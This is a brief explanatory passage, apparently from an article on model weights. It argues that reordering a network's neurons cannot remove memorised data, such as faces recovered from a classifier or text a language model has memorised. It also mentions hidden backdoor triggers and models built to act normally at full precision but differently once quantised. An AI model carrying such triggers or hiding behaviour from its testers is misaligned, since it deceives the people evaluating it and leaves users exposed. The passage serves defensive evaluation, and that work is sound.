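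Reordering preserves the function the network computes, so it can't remove anything stored in that function. The 17 faces that Song and colleagues recovered came from the classifier's answers, and they would still be recoverable after any reordering. Text that a language model has memorised would also survive, as would a hidden trigger that makes it misbehave. Removing these requires changing what the model does, and finding them requires testing its behaviour. Those tests have to use the version that people will run, because a model can be made to behave normally at full precision and differently once rounded.
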